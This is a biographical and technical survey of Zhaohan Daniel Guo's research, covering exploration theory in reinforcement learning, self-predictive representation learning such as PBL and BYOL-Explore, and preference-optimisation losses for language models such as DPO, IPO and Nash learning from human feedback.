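# Zhaohan Daniel Guo: a research career from Carnegie Mellon to Google DeepMind

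## Education and the doctoral thesis on exploration

Zhaohan Daniel Guo is a researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Guo received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019 and has published with colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since 2018. The early work is about how a program should explore an unfamiliar environment, and includes mistake bounds for small grid mazes. The later papers, most by large groups, are about learning to summarise observations by making predictions, and about training language models on human preferences, including loss functions for these models.

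### Studies and first papers

Guo studied for a Bachelor of Science at the University of Toronto from 2009 to 2013 and began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2013. These dates come from *About Me*, a mirrored copy of the personal page Guo kept as a fifth-year student, which is the only source for the Toronto years. Guo's adviser was Emma Brunskill, who works on reinforcement learning and its uses in education. She joined Carnegie Mellon in 2011 and left for Stanford in 2017, according to *Emma Brunskill*, a copy of her Wikipedia article. Guo's doctorate is from Carnegie Mellon, but the *Group* page of Brunskill's Stanford laboratory lists Guo as a former doctoral student whose next post was research scientist at DeepMind.

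Guo's first publication, *Joint Semantic Utterance Classification and Slot Filling with Recursive Neural Networks* (2014), was about language rather than exploration. It presents a single network that identifies what a voice assistant's user wants and picks out the details, such as the city and date in a flight request. The network follows the sentence's parse tree and combines word vectors at each branch until one vector represents the whole sentence. On ATIS, a standard set of flight-booking requests, it identified the intent 95.4% of the time and scored 93.96 out of 100 on the details, compared with 96.98 and 94.35 for the best earlier systems in the comparison. On data from Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, it was slightly worse than the baseline on intent and slightly better on details. The gain was mostly simplicity, since one model did about as well as two. Guo's coauthors were Gokhan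 Tur, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig. The paper lists all four authors under Microsoft Research, although Guo was a doctoral student at the time. Judging by dblp's *Zhaohan Guo*, an entry in a large online bibliography of computer science, Guo did not publish on language again until 2023.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *Directed Exploration for Improved Sample Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (CMU-CS-18-126), is dated February 2019. Brunskill chaired the committee. The other members were Drew Bagnell, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Rémi Munos of Google DeepMind, who became one of Guo's most regular co-authors. The four central chapters are based on papers Guo wrote with Brunskill, one of them also with Yao Liu. In the acknowledgements, Guo credits Liu especially with the theoretical machinery. The preface also lists a 2018 paper that Guo wrote with DeepMind researchers but left out of the main text.

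### Counting mistakes

An agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

The usual mathematical form of this is a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, which depends only on the current state and action. R(s, a) is the expected reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it from that state onward. The agent starts out knowing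 neither T nor R and has to learn what it needs by trying actions.

Sample efficiency concerns how much trial and error an agent needs to learn a task. Guo's motivating example is the Atari game Pong, which an early deep-learning agent could take 13 million steps, or more than 60 hours of play, to learn. A person may need less than an hour. Such slow learning is tolerable in a video game, but much less so when each step moves a real robot or is part of a health-care trial.

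The thesis measures efficiency with a framework called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Let V be the value of the agent's current behavior in a state and V* the best value possible there. A step counts as a mistake if V + ε < V*, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. An algorithm is PAC if, with high probability, the total number of mistakes it ever makes stays below some polynomial in the problem's parameters, such as the number of states, the number of actions and 1/ε. Guo acknowledges one limitation of this measure, which is that it classes every step as either a mistake or near-optimal, so a step just over the tolerance counts the same as a disastrous one.

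### Why bonuses can miss the prize

Guo's running example is a row of states. The agent starts partway along the row and can go left, right, up or down. Left and right move it one place, while up and down send it back to the start. The right-hand end gives a reward of 1 and is easy to find. The left-hand end gives a reward of 5 but may be far away. No other state gives a reward, and the agent begins with none of this information.

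The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time, and many deep-learning agents of the period did little more than that. Random exploration fails badly here. Half of all random actions are up or down, which cause a reset, so if the left end is N states away, an agent acting at random reaches it without a reset with probability at most 0.5^N, or about one in a million for N = 20. The true probability is lower because some of the other moves go right.

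A better-informed agent can add a reward bonus to its estimate of the reward for an unfamiliar state, and the bonus grows with the agent's uncertainty. In a small environment the agent can count its visits and compute the bonus exactly, and algorithms of this type have good PAC bounds. In a large environment it has to approximate the bonus, and the approximation varies. Suppose the agent has already found the reward of 1 on the right, and its bonus for the left end is 0.9 seven times in ten and 1.1 the rest of the time. The left end then looks worth 0.96 on average, which is less than 1, so the agent keeps going right and never finds the reward of 5 on the left.

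A second difficulty is speed. Bonuses shrink as the agent explores, so a neural network learning values from them has to track values that keep changing, and it may need many updates before a change in the bonus alters what the agent does. Whitney and colleagues (2021) saw the same problem as Guo. In *Rethinking Exploration for Sample-Efficient Policy Learning*, they named slow adaptation to decaying bonuses as one of three faults that had limited such methods, but they kept the bonus in a modified form.

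Guo's answer, directed exploration, uses the same uncertainty in a different way:

1. Score states by how uncertain the agent is about them, and pick a goal from among the highest scores.
2. Head for that goal with a goal-conditioned policy π(s, g), a rule for getting from state s to goal g, until the agent arrives or a time limit runs out.
3. Pick another goal and repeat.

The uncertainty scores only affect which goals the agent picks, so when they change, what it has learned about travelling between states still holds. In the chain, a score that wavers between 0.9 and 1.1 keeps the left end near the top of the list, so the agent commits to going there reasonably often. This depends on the agent choosing among several high-scoring states. If it only ever chose the top one, it might never go to a state that is always a close second, which is the same fault Guo finds in bonuses.

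### What the theory chapters prove

The cleanest theorem in the thesis, oddly, does not need directed exploration at all. It concerns one decision-maker who runs K copies of the same task at once, with every copy taking a step at the same time. Guo and Brunskill (2015), in *Concurrent PAC RL*, took an existing algorithm called MBIE, which acts on the most optimistic model that its data allow, and simply pooled the data from all the copies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, K copies that share nothing have a mistake bound of

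K · S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶),

where S and A now stand for the numbers of states and actions. With pooling the bound becomes

S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) + SA(K−1) / (ε(1−γ)²).

K now appears in the small term instead of the large one. Dividing the first bound by the second gives a speed-up of roughly K as long as K is no more than S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). For a task with 10 states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that limit is ten million copies. The gain tails off gradually, with a ratio of about K/2 at the limit, and far beyond it extra copies hardly help. This is because copies acting in step duplicate one another's errors. If all K of them try the same bad action before any has seen the result, they make K mistakes and learn only what they could have learned from one.

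This is a ratio of two upper bounds, so the ratio of actual mistakes could be different. In a test on a three-by-three grid, averaged over 100 runs, going from one copy to ten added very few mistakes in total, which is consistent with the theory.

Directed exploration is useful when the copies are not all alike, as when users of an online course fall into a few unknown types. The agent then has to group the copies by type before it can pool their data. Ordinary optimistic algorithms are poor at this because they aim at near-optimal behaviour and may never visit the states where two types differ. Guo and Brunskill's procedure seeks out under-visited state-action pairs until it has visited every pair often enough, then groups the copies whose estimates agree and pools their data. The proof needs two assumptions: any two types must differ by a definite gap somewhere, and the agent must be able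 to get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. The thesis calls both mild, but the benefit of pooling depends heavily on the first. If the gap is as small as the accuracy the agent needs anyway, grouping the copies takes as much experience as learning each task separately, and the benefit disappears. A year after Guo and Brunskill's bounds appeared, Pazis and Parr (2016), in *Efficient PAC-Optimal Exploration in Concurrent, Continuous State MDPs with Delayed Updates*, reported a drastic improvement on earlier concurrent bounds and extended the setting to continuous states.

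The other doctoral papers study variations of the problem. *PAC Continuous State Online Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Identification* (Liu, Guo and Brunskill, 2016) handles tasks that arrive one after another by steering the agent to the states that best reveal which known type a new task belongs to. In a 2018 workshop paper on feature selection, which became the fourth chapter of the thesis, Guo and Brunskill showed that an agent can discard irrelevant features of its environment by noting which goals it fails to reach, since a failure means that its model is wrong somewhere. The resulting bound has ε to the tenth power in the denominator, and Guo states in the thesis that the algorithm is not meant to be practical. dblp lists two more papers, both outside the main text of the thesis. One, with Shayan Doroudi and Brunskill in 2016, gives a PAC algorithm for episodic POMDPs, tasks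 in which the agent cannot observe the full state. The other, with Philip Thomas and Brunskill in 2017, covers off-policy evaluation over long horizons, which means estimating how well one policy would do from data that a different policy collected.

### Three small tests

The last main chapter extends directed exploration to neural networks, where an agent cannot compute the route to a goal exactly. Guo and Brunskill (2019) released the same method and tests that June in a preprint, *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps a buffer of states it has seen, each with an uncertainty score equal to the error of a small network that tries to predict the next state. In half of its episodes, the agent follows its current best policy. In the other half, it draws a goal at random from a set number of the most uncertain states in the buffer, pursues it for a fixed number of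 steps, takes one random action and draws again. A second learner trains the goal-conditioned policy, partly from failed attempts. If the agent sets out for one state and ends up in another, the training data treat the state it reached as the goal.

The first test, which needs no neural network, uses a 40-state version of the chain with the start in the middle and the reward at the left end. Results are averaged over 100 runs. Guo compared directed exploration with Q-learning, a standard method, using a count-based bonus and some random actions. Directed exploration learned much faster, because a random action on the way to the goal could send the Q-learning agent back to the start. MBIE, which builds a model of the environment and plans with it, was faster than both. Guo accepts that directed exploration may therefore have no strict benefit over a bonus when the agent can plan with a good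 model. The chain is also close to a worst case for random actions, and Guo concedes in the thesis that commitment to a goal matters most where small mistakes have severe consequences.

Guo compared four agents over 10 runs on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. All four used DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. The agent that pursued uncertain goals learned fastest, and the agent that pursued random goals came second. Plain DQN and DQN with a bonus tied for last. The bonus agent covered no more of the state space than the plain one, although its bonus came from the same prediction error that had worked well for directed exploration. The experiment does not test the argument from the chain, because Guo set K to 1. The directed agent therefore always pursued the single most uncertain state and could not benefit from spreading its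 visits over several states with close scores.

The third test was the hardest, and its result is more mixed. In FetchPush, a simulated robot arm has to push a box to a target spot on a table. Guo kept the spot fixed and hid it from the agent. The base method was DDPG, a counterpart of DQN for continuous movements, and K was 100. Over 5 runs, the agent with uncertain goals again learned fastest, but this time the bonus beat plain DDPG and also explored better than directed exploration with random goals. Guo's explanation is that the goal-conditioned policy took much longer to learn here than in Mountain Car, so for much of training the agent could not reliably reach its goals. However, the bonus worked only after careful rescaling, whereas directed exploration used the raw prediction error.

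Ten runs of a toy problem and five of one robot task can show that a mechanism works and suggest why, but they cannot establish that directed exploration is better in general. The thesis claims only that it is "sometimes more efficient". Both neural tests also measure uncertainty by prediction error, which Guo calls noisy and unsophisticated. They show that directed exploration works better than a bonus when the measure of uncertainty is poor, but not how it would compare with a bonus that had a good one. Guo did not try the method on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game that the thesis gives as its example of an agent learning nothing for lack of exploration. Researchers at Uber had just made a large advance on that game with Go-Explore, which also returns to promising states before exploring further. But Go-Explore returned to them by replaying stored actions in an environment with no randomness,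 and as Guo pointed out, it had so many other parts that no one could tell how much the returning contributed.

dblp records no conference version of the 2019 preprint. The closing pages of the thesis say where the difficulty lay: an agent can only commit to a goal if it can learn efficiently how to get there. Where it cannot observe the underlying state, it is not even clear what a goal would be, and the agent would first have to learn a suitable representation, an internal summary of its observations that could stand in for the state.

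## Work at DeepMind on representations learned by prediction

Guo's work on representations began before the thesis was complete. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) asked whether a neural network can learn a good summary of an environment it only partly sees, just by practising predictions. The paper came out in November 2018, three months before the date on the thesis, and lists Guo's address as DeepMind in London without specifying whether Guo was an intern or an employee. Later addresses do not show when Guo moved either, because Guo and Brunskill's preprint of June 2019 still lists Guo at Carnegie Mellon.

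### Belief states

An agent walking through a building sees only what is in front of it. The ideal summary of its situation is a belief state, a probability distribution over the environment's possible states given every observation and action so far. The belief state contains everything in that history that is relevant to the future, so the agent can forget the rest. Calculating it exactly requires a model of the environment, which the agent usually lacks. Guo and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which updates a vector of numbers after each observation and action, and checked whether the vector came to contain the same information as the belief state.

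Guo and his colleagues compared three training objectives. In frame prediction, the network predicts the next image from its current vector and the next action. In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), an existing method, it learns to distinguish a real future observation from a random one. CPC|Action, the group's own variant, also gives the network the actions the agent takes before that future observation. Frame prediction can only learn the average of the possible next images. The contrastive methods can represent a distribution over possible observations, but they can also ignore any detail that does not help distinguish real observations from random ones.

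Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to read the agent's position, orientation and past path from its representation, without letting that network alter the representation. Earlier researchers had mostly judged representations by how well an agent played using them. In a small grid room where the agent could see only the squares around it, the decoded belief at first covered every position consistent with its moves. When the agent saw the top wall at step 32, the belief shrank to three neighbouring states, and it took about 20 more steps to settle on one.

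The main tests used four 3D environments. Predicting further ahead helped the contrastive methods a great deal. In the most visually complex environment, a hilly outdoor terrain, CPC's error on position and orientation fell from 3.39 to 2.28 when it predicted up to 30 steps ahead instead of one. For CPC|Action the error fell from 3.35 to 1.59, compared with 1.83 for frame prediction. The evidence that knowing the actions helps is weaker. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, and the error ranges overlap. In a maze, frame prediction did as well as 30-step CPC|Action, and in a nearly symmetrical room CPC did better than CPC|Action.

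When object positions changed from one episode to the next, none of the methods learned where the objects were. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on what the agent would see later, so they built a room where touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point. CPC|Action's error on object positions was 0.086 there, compared with 0.164 in a similar room where the objects did nothing. A representation trained by prediction keeps information that helps with the prediction and loses much of the rest, so what it learns depends heavily on the prediction task.

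### Predicting a learned summary

Raw images are an awkward prediction target because most of the pixels may be irrelevant to the task, and a small but important object adds little to the error. In *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Bernardo Avila Pires and colleagues (2020) instead had the agent predict a learned summary of the future observation. This is self-prediction, in which a network learns by predicting its own later or alternative representations. Guo and Avila Pires shared first authorship.

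Their method, PBL, trains two kinds of vector. B_t summarises the agent's whole history up to time t, and Z_t summarises the single observation at time t. Training has two parts:

1. Starting from B_t and the actions that follow, the agent predicts Z_{t+k}, the summary of what it will see k steps later. It adjusts the history summary to reduce the squared error ‖g(B_{t,k}) − Z_{t+k}‖², where B_{t,k} is B_t carried forward through those k actions and g is a small network.
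2. Starting from Z_t, the agent predicts B_t, and adjusts the observation summary to reduce ‖g′(Z_t) − B_t‖².

In each part, training updates only the side making the prediction and holds the target fixed. Suppose the agent has to find a key to open a door. Every history that ends at the open door includes finding the key, so the second part trains the summary of the open door to include information about the key. The first part then trains the agent to predict that summary from earlier histories.

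The main test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 navigation and puzzle tasks in 3D. A single agent had to learn all of them without being told which task it was playing. Over 16 runs, PBL did better than CPC, pixel control (the leading technique of the time) and a method that predicts images. It performed better the further ahead it predicted, though the gains shrank. When Guo and colleagues switched off the second part, which left Z_t as a random function of the observation instead of a learned one, predicting further ahead made no difference.

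PBL's benefit was small on 57 Atari games. It was clearly better than every other method in seven games, and no method was clearly better than PBL in the rest. Guo and colleagues suggested that this was because an Atari screen shows nearly everything the agent needs, so there is less to remember.

Two months later many of the same researchers applied self-prediction to photographs. The method of Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, usually known as BYOL, works as follows:

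1. Make two altered versions of one image, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Pass one version through an "online" network and the other through a "target" network.
3. Train the online network to predict the target network's output.
4. Move the target network slightly towards the online one, by setting its weights to α times their old values plus (1 − α) times the online network's weights. With α = 0.99, the target closes 1% of the gap at each step.

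The slowly moving target was new, since PBL had used its current networks as targets. Most rival methods were contrastive, meaning that they also trained on negative pairs, which are views of unrelated images that the network learns to keep apart. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains, supplying enough of these pairs takes large batches, memory banks or special selection procedures. BYOL needed no negative pairs, and in 2020 it set a record on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in a test that trains only a simple linear classifier on top of the finished representation. Guo was the ninth of 14 authors and was not among the five who shared first authorship.

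### Why the outputs do not collapse

BYOL looks as if it should fail. Its two networks could reduce the prediction error to zero by giving the same output for every image, but the representation would then be useless. Negative pairs prevent this, because a network with one constant output cannot keep unrelated images apart, but BYOL does not use them. Meta AI's *Demystifying a key self-supervised learning technique* calls learning without negative pairs "counterintuitive".

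PBL has the same apparent flaw. Guo and colleagues hypothesized that its random starting point protects it. At first the targets are random functions of the observations, and predicting even those requires real information. The improved summaries then become better targets. To check for collapse, the group gave PBL an extra target that was random and fixed, so it could not collapse. Performance was identical, which is good evidence that PBL was not collapsing but does not explain why.

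Yunhao Tang, Guo and 14 colleagues worked out an explanation for a simplified case in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let x stand for the current state and y for the next one, each written as a vector with a single 1 in it. A matrix Φ turns a state into k features, Φᵀx, and a k-by-k matrix P predicts the next state's features from the current ones. The prediction error is

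e = PᵀΦᵀx − Φᵀy,

and learning reduces the average of ‖e‖² while treating the target Φᵀy as fixed. The argument makes two further assumptions. P is always the best possible predictor for the current features, and Φ changes smoothly, in tiny steps down the gradient.

The best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features it uses, so ΦᵀE[xeᵀ] = 0. Up to a constant, the change in Φ at each moment is −E[xeᵀ]Pᵀ. Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives zero, and it follows that

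d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = 0.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. If every state had the same features, this matrix would have rank one, so two or more features that start out linearly independent can never collapse in that way. The predictor already combines the existing features in the best way, so the remaining updates push the features in new directions and cannot shrink them. If training also adjusted the target, the features could reduce the error by shrinking, and the argument would fail.

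Showing that the features are useful, as well as that they avoid collapse, takes stronger assumptions. Learning must sample all states equally often, and a move from one state to another must be as likely as the reverse. Under these assumptions, the features tend towards the main eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which are roughly the patterns that last longest as the agent moves around. The argument doesn't rely on BYOL's slow target, which is consistent with PBL having worked without one. But real networks are not linear and their predictors are never exactly optimal, so the result is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a guarantee.

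### Prediction error as a reward bonus

Guo had argued against reward bonuses in the thesis but was soon working on them. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent that receives extra reward for novelty. Its successor, Agent57, was the first deep-learning agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. dblp lists Guo as fourth of 11 authors on *Never Give Up* and sixth of seven on the Agent57 paper. Guo was also first author of a 2021 preprint, *Geometric Entropic Exploration*, which took a different approach, encouraging the agent to spread its visits over many states.

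*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) then combined exploration with self-prediction. Guo is the first of 14 authors, eight of whom contributed equally. The agent summarises its history and uses that summary and its planned actions to predict summaries of future observations, as in PBL. A slowly moving target network provides the summaries to be predicted, as in BYOL. Reducing the prediction error trains the representation. The error also serves as the exploration bonus, because a large error suggests that the agent has reached something it does not yet understand.

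The bonus for reaching an observation starts as the sum of the errors the agent made in predicting it from several earlier moments. The agent divides this sum by a running estimate of the standard deviation, which keeps the bonus at a steady scale as the predictions improve. It can then subtract the running average and set negative results to zero, so that only observations with above-average prediction errors earn a bonus. The agent learns from the game's reward plus a small multiple of this bonus.

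DM-HARD-8, the harder of the two test suites, has eight 3D tasks in which the agent must handle several objects in the right order to reach an apple, the only source of reward. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make much progress. A single BYOL-Explore agent, trained on all eight tasks at once without demonstrations, did well on five of them and outscored humans on four. It did poorly on two others, *Remember Sensor* and *Push Blocks*, as did every other method in the comparison. Agents using RND and ICM, two well-known bonus methods, earned no reward on most of the tasks.

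On the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, the standard version of BYOL-Explore was only "almost superhuman" on average. The abstract's claim of superhuman play on all ten is based on a variant that predicted one step ahead and trained on sequences twice as long. In Montezuma's Revenge, the thesis's example of a hard game, BYOL-Explore visited more than 20 rooms on average with no reward from the game, compared with 17 in the best published result for RND. These scores are from 2022 and come from three training runs per setting.

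In the most informative experiment, replacing the learned targets with fixed random ones sharply reduced performance on both suites. But on one DM-HARD-8 task, *Navigate Cubes*, the random targets did just as well, and so did RND, which also predicts a random function. Guo and colleagues think random targets lead an agent to move around and see new places, which was enough for that task. The other tasks required the agent to experiment with objects and tools.

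The thesis had criticised methods like BYOL-Explore, whose bonus changes throughout training. Dividing by the standard deviation was meant to counter this, but it steadies only the overall size of the bonus, not where in the environment the bonus is high. Ignoring all but the largest errors is closer to the thesis, where the agent chose its goals from a short list of the most uncertain states. On Atari, omitting this step cut the median human-normalised score by almost half but had little effect on the number of games in which the agent reached human level.

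The results weaken one part of the thesis's case. Guo had tested bonuses based on a crude measure of uncertainty, but BYOL-Explore shows that a bonus can work very well when the agent measures surprise in a good learned representation. The results do not show that a bonus is better than committing to goals, because the comparison included no goal-seeking agent. Guo and colleagues give one practical reason to prefer their method to Go-Explore, which has to store states to return to and needs environment-specific settings. A bonus also avoids the difficulty the thesis ended on, since the agent needs no goals.

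The method has a weakness when part of the environment is truly random. The agent can never learn to predict that part, so the error there stays high however often the agent visits. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with "fairly deterministic dynamics" and name NetHack, a game with a great deal of chance, as a future challenge.

### Actions, and a loss that rules out collapse

The 2022 theory assumed that the agent follows a fixed policy and that the predictor does not know which action the agent takes, although PBL and BYOL-Explore both relied on predictors that know the action. In a corridor where the agent goes left and right equally often, its average next position is its current one, so a predictor that does not know the action learns little about the effect of either move. Khimya Khetarpal, Guo and eight colleagues extended the analysis to predictors that know the action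 in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and found that these did better overall in their experiments. The paper appeared in 2025 at AISTATS, a machine-learning and statistics conference.

Researchers still use this kind of prediction to train agents on many tasks at once. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent uses its current internal state and action to predict its next internal state, its reward and whether the episode will end. As in PBL, these predictions are used only to improve the representation, not to plan.

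Guo's most recent paper on the subject, *Representation Learning via Non-Contrastive Mutual Information* (2025), is again about images and collapse. Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues looked for an objective that cannot collapse and does not need negative pairs. Their slides for AISTATS 2026 show why they still wanted one. They list possible collapse and a gap between theory and practice as drawbacks of BYOL and similar methods. For contrastive methods, they list a noisy loss, which comes from comparing every data point with every other.

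They began with an existing contrastive objective, the spectral contrastive loss. If f(x) is the network's output for one view of an image, x⁺ is another view of the same image and x′ is a view of an unrelated one, this loss is

−2E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x′))²].

The first term rewards agreement between two views of one image, and the second penalises similarity between unrelated images. A network with a constant output can reach a loss of −1 at best, while one with k uncorrelated, equally strong features that are the same for both views can reach −k, so collapse is never the best solution. The second term is difficult because it compares images in pairs, but these comparisons are not essential, since the term equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ], which is an average over single images.

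Guo and colleagues converted the spectral contrastive loss into a more general form without pairwise comparisons, which they call the Mutual Information Non-Contrastive (MINC) loss. Mutual information measures how much information one view of an image gives about another, and keeping it in the objective prevents collapse. MINC consistently did better than the spectral contrastive loss on ImageNet, but this result alone does not show that MINC is better than BYOL.

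## Learning from human preferences in language models

Guo returned to language research in 2023, nine years after the paper on voice assistants. Guo and other DeepMind researchers studied how to train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In their papers, they question whether a single score per answer can represent those judgements, and whether a model can learn enough from a fixed set of answers.

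### Preference pairs, DPO and IPO

The training data are preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a person's verdict on which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). It assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which rates answers much as the Elo system rates chess players. The developer then trains the policy, which is now the language model itself, to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. A KL penalty discourages straying. It is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers from the trained policy π. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and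 colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, let

h = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)).

The quantity h measures how far training has moved the odds towards the preferred answer. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(τh), which keeps falling as h grows.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), including Guo, showed that this goes wrong when raters are unanimous. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits only if A's score is infinitely higher, and an infinite reward outweighs any penalty. The best policy under DPO then never gives answer B, whatever the value of τ. Small samples are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and only three of them compare the pair,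 all three will choose A about half the time. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most public datasets record only a single rater's verdict or the majority's. Nearly every preference in them therefore looks unanimous. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF suffers less because its reward model never reaches infinite scores in practice.

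Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises a probability, which can never exceed 1:

P(π ≻ μ) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here μ is the policy that wrote the answers in the dataset, and P(π ≻ μ) is the probability that a person prefers an answer from π to one from μ. Azar and colleagues turned this into a loss as follows:

1. The policy that maximises the expression gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ).
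2. Comparing two answers y and y′ cancels the constant of proportionality. The shift in their log-odds is h(y, y′) = (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ))/τ.
3. The dataset does not contain these probabilities, only verdicts. But the squared error has the same minimum if a single verdict replaces the difference in probabilities, counting 1 if the person preferred y and 0 otherwise.
4. Each pair then supplies two targets. Taken in the order (y_w, y_l), the target for h is 1/τ, and in the reverse order it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant, (h − 1/(2τ))².

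DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss rises once h exceeds 1/(2τ). Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and everyone prefers A. DPO pushes the probability of A towards 100% at any τ. Under IPO, that probability ends at σ(1/(2τ)), which is about 73% for τ = 0.5 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1. Stopping DPO early would also limit the drift, but IPO lets the developer set the limit in the loss itself. Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference only on toy problems with three or four possible answers, and left language models to later work.

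*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) then put both losses into one family, whose members apply different convex functions to h. A logistic curve gives DPO, a parabola gives IPO and a hinge gives SLiC, another method of the time. The shape of the curve determines how strongly the loss holds the policy near the reference, and this effect differs subtly from that of a KL penalty.

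### Limits of the IPO loss

IPO sets a target for how far the odds between two answers should shift from those of the reference policy. Chen and colleagues proved that if the reference policy favours the worse answer strongly enough, the trained policy can reach zero loss while still favouring it. For example, with τ = 0.5, the target shift in the log-ratio is 1. If the reference log-ratio is −2, the worse answer starts about 7.4 times as likely as the better one. Perfect training raises the log-ratio to −1, which leaves the worse answer 2.7 times as likely. In this example, the better answer would come out ahead only if τ were below 0.25.

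Part of this limit comes with any penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. DPO has no such limit when preferences are unanimous, but in practice it rarely corrects the order either. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order were in the right order when the validation loss was lowest. Ranking a given pair correctly is also different from writing good answers. In the same study, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions as the model moved further from the reference policy.

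The quantity h depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. If training halves both probabilities, h does not change, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has rated. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) made this criticism within months after IPO appeared. Azar and colleagues had proved that their loss has a unique solution, but only if the dataset's policy can produce every answer the reference policy can. A finite set of text pairs cannot come close to covering all those answers.

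IPO's solution also depends on which answers the raters compared. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary RLHF with an unusual reward, the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the reference policy. On this view IPO still gives each answer a score, but the score depends on what the answer is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this effect because its formula separates the roles of π_ref, which sets the starting weight of each answer, and μ, which enters only through the exponent. A toy test in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates how lopsided sampling can harm the result. Three answers had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and the third. With a one-parameter policy, DPO and IPO both favoured the first answer over the better second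 one. The average reward was 0.895 for DPO and 0.969 for IPO, compared with 1 for choosing at random.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The choice of opponent matters most when no answer is best against all the others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which Guo also co-authored, gives an example with three raters. One ranks the answers C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. IPO would favour A if most of the answers in the dataset were B, and B if most were C.

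Munos and colleagues replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent a cycle. They treated training as a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, minus its own KL penalty and plus its opponent's. The goal of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is to find the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat in this game. The KL penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this goal for this kind of learning, and Munos and colleagues with later taking up a version that has the KL penalty.

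Without a penalty, the equilibrium of the three-rater cycle gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Every policy wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture, whereas a policy that always answered A would lose to C two times in three. Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures represent a divided public better. Suppose one group of people prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another C to A, and each is indifferent about the other comparisons. If the first group is 30% of the public and the others 35% each, maximising a fitted reward gives B every time. If the first group grows to just over a third, the choice switches to A. The equilibrium in the 30% case is 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, and it changes only gradually as the groups change size. However, each user gets a random draw from the mixture, whichever group they belong to.

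Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium by repeating three steps, with a learning rate η:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy, by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by π_ref(y)^(ητ) and rescaling.
2. For each answer, find the probability P that it beats an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability for that answer by exp(ηP) and rescale. The result is the new policy.

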